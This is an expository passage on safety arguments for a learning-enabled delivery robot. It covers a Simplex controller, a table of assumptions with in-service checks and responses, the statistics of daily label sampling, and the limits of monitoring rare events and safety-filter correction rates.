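Engineers can write the assumption behind a guarantee into a safety argument and check it while the system is in use. A safety argument, or safety case, sets out why a system is acceptably safe, the evidence for each step and the assumptions behind it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that testing and verification before deployment will leave gaps in an open environment. To close those gaps, it uses a Simplex design that lets the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its use hold.

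Part of such an argument for the delivery robot might look like this.

| Assumption | Check in service | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The robot can brake at 1 m/s² | Measure the braking at every stop | Lower the speed limit |
| The scanner is accurate to within 10 cm | Scan a target at the depot every morning | Keep the robot in the depot |
| The component mislabels at most 5% of scenes | People label 100 random scenes a day | Recall the robots or limit their routes |
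| The model and camera settings are those that the engineers tested | Compare version numbers at start-up | Restore the tested version |

The robot can measure its own braking within seconds, but a target at the depot provides no evidence about thin chains. The labelling check needs people and detects problems only after the robots have acted on the labels. Suppose the company raises an alarm when at least five of the day's 100 scenes are wrong. If the true failure rate is 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every ten months. If the rate jumps to 10%, the check has a 98% chance of detecting it on the first day.

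These checks work badly for rare events. If the injury rate rose tenfold, from one per million hours to one per 100,000, the fleet of 200 robots would still take 50 days on average to injure someone. The engineers therefore need to watch more common events, such as emergency stops or corrections by the safety filter, which the robots can count without labels.

The filter's correction rate is an imperfect warning that a component is getting worse. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the filter corrected about a quarter of commands, and this share barely changed when they altered how the robot model ran. They concluded that it depended on the arrangement of the arm and the obstacle rather than on the model's settings. A rise in corrections might therefore mean that the pavements are busier, and a component can get worse at labelling without causing more corrections.

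The argument also covers only the assumptions someone wrote down. If an unlisted change, such as stronger image compression, makes the labels less accurate, the daily sample would show a large drop but not its cause. A smaller drop confined to an unusual kind of scene might go unnoticed until it caused an accident. Investigators could then add the missing assumption to the argument, along with a check for it.
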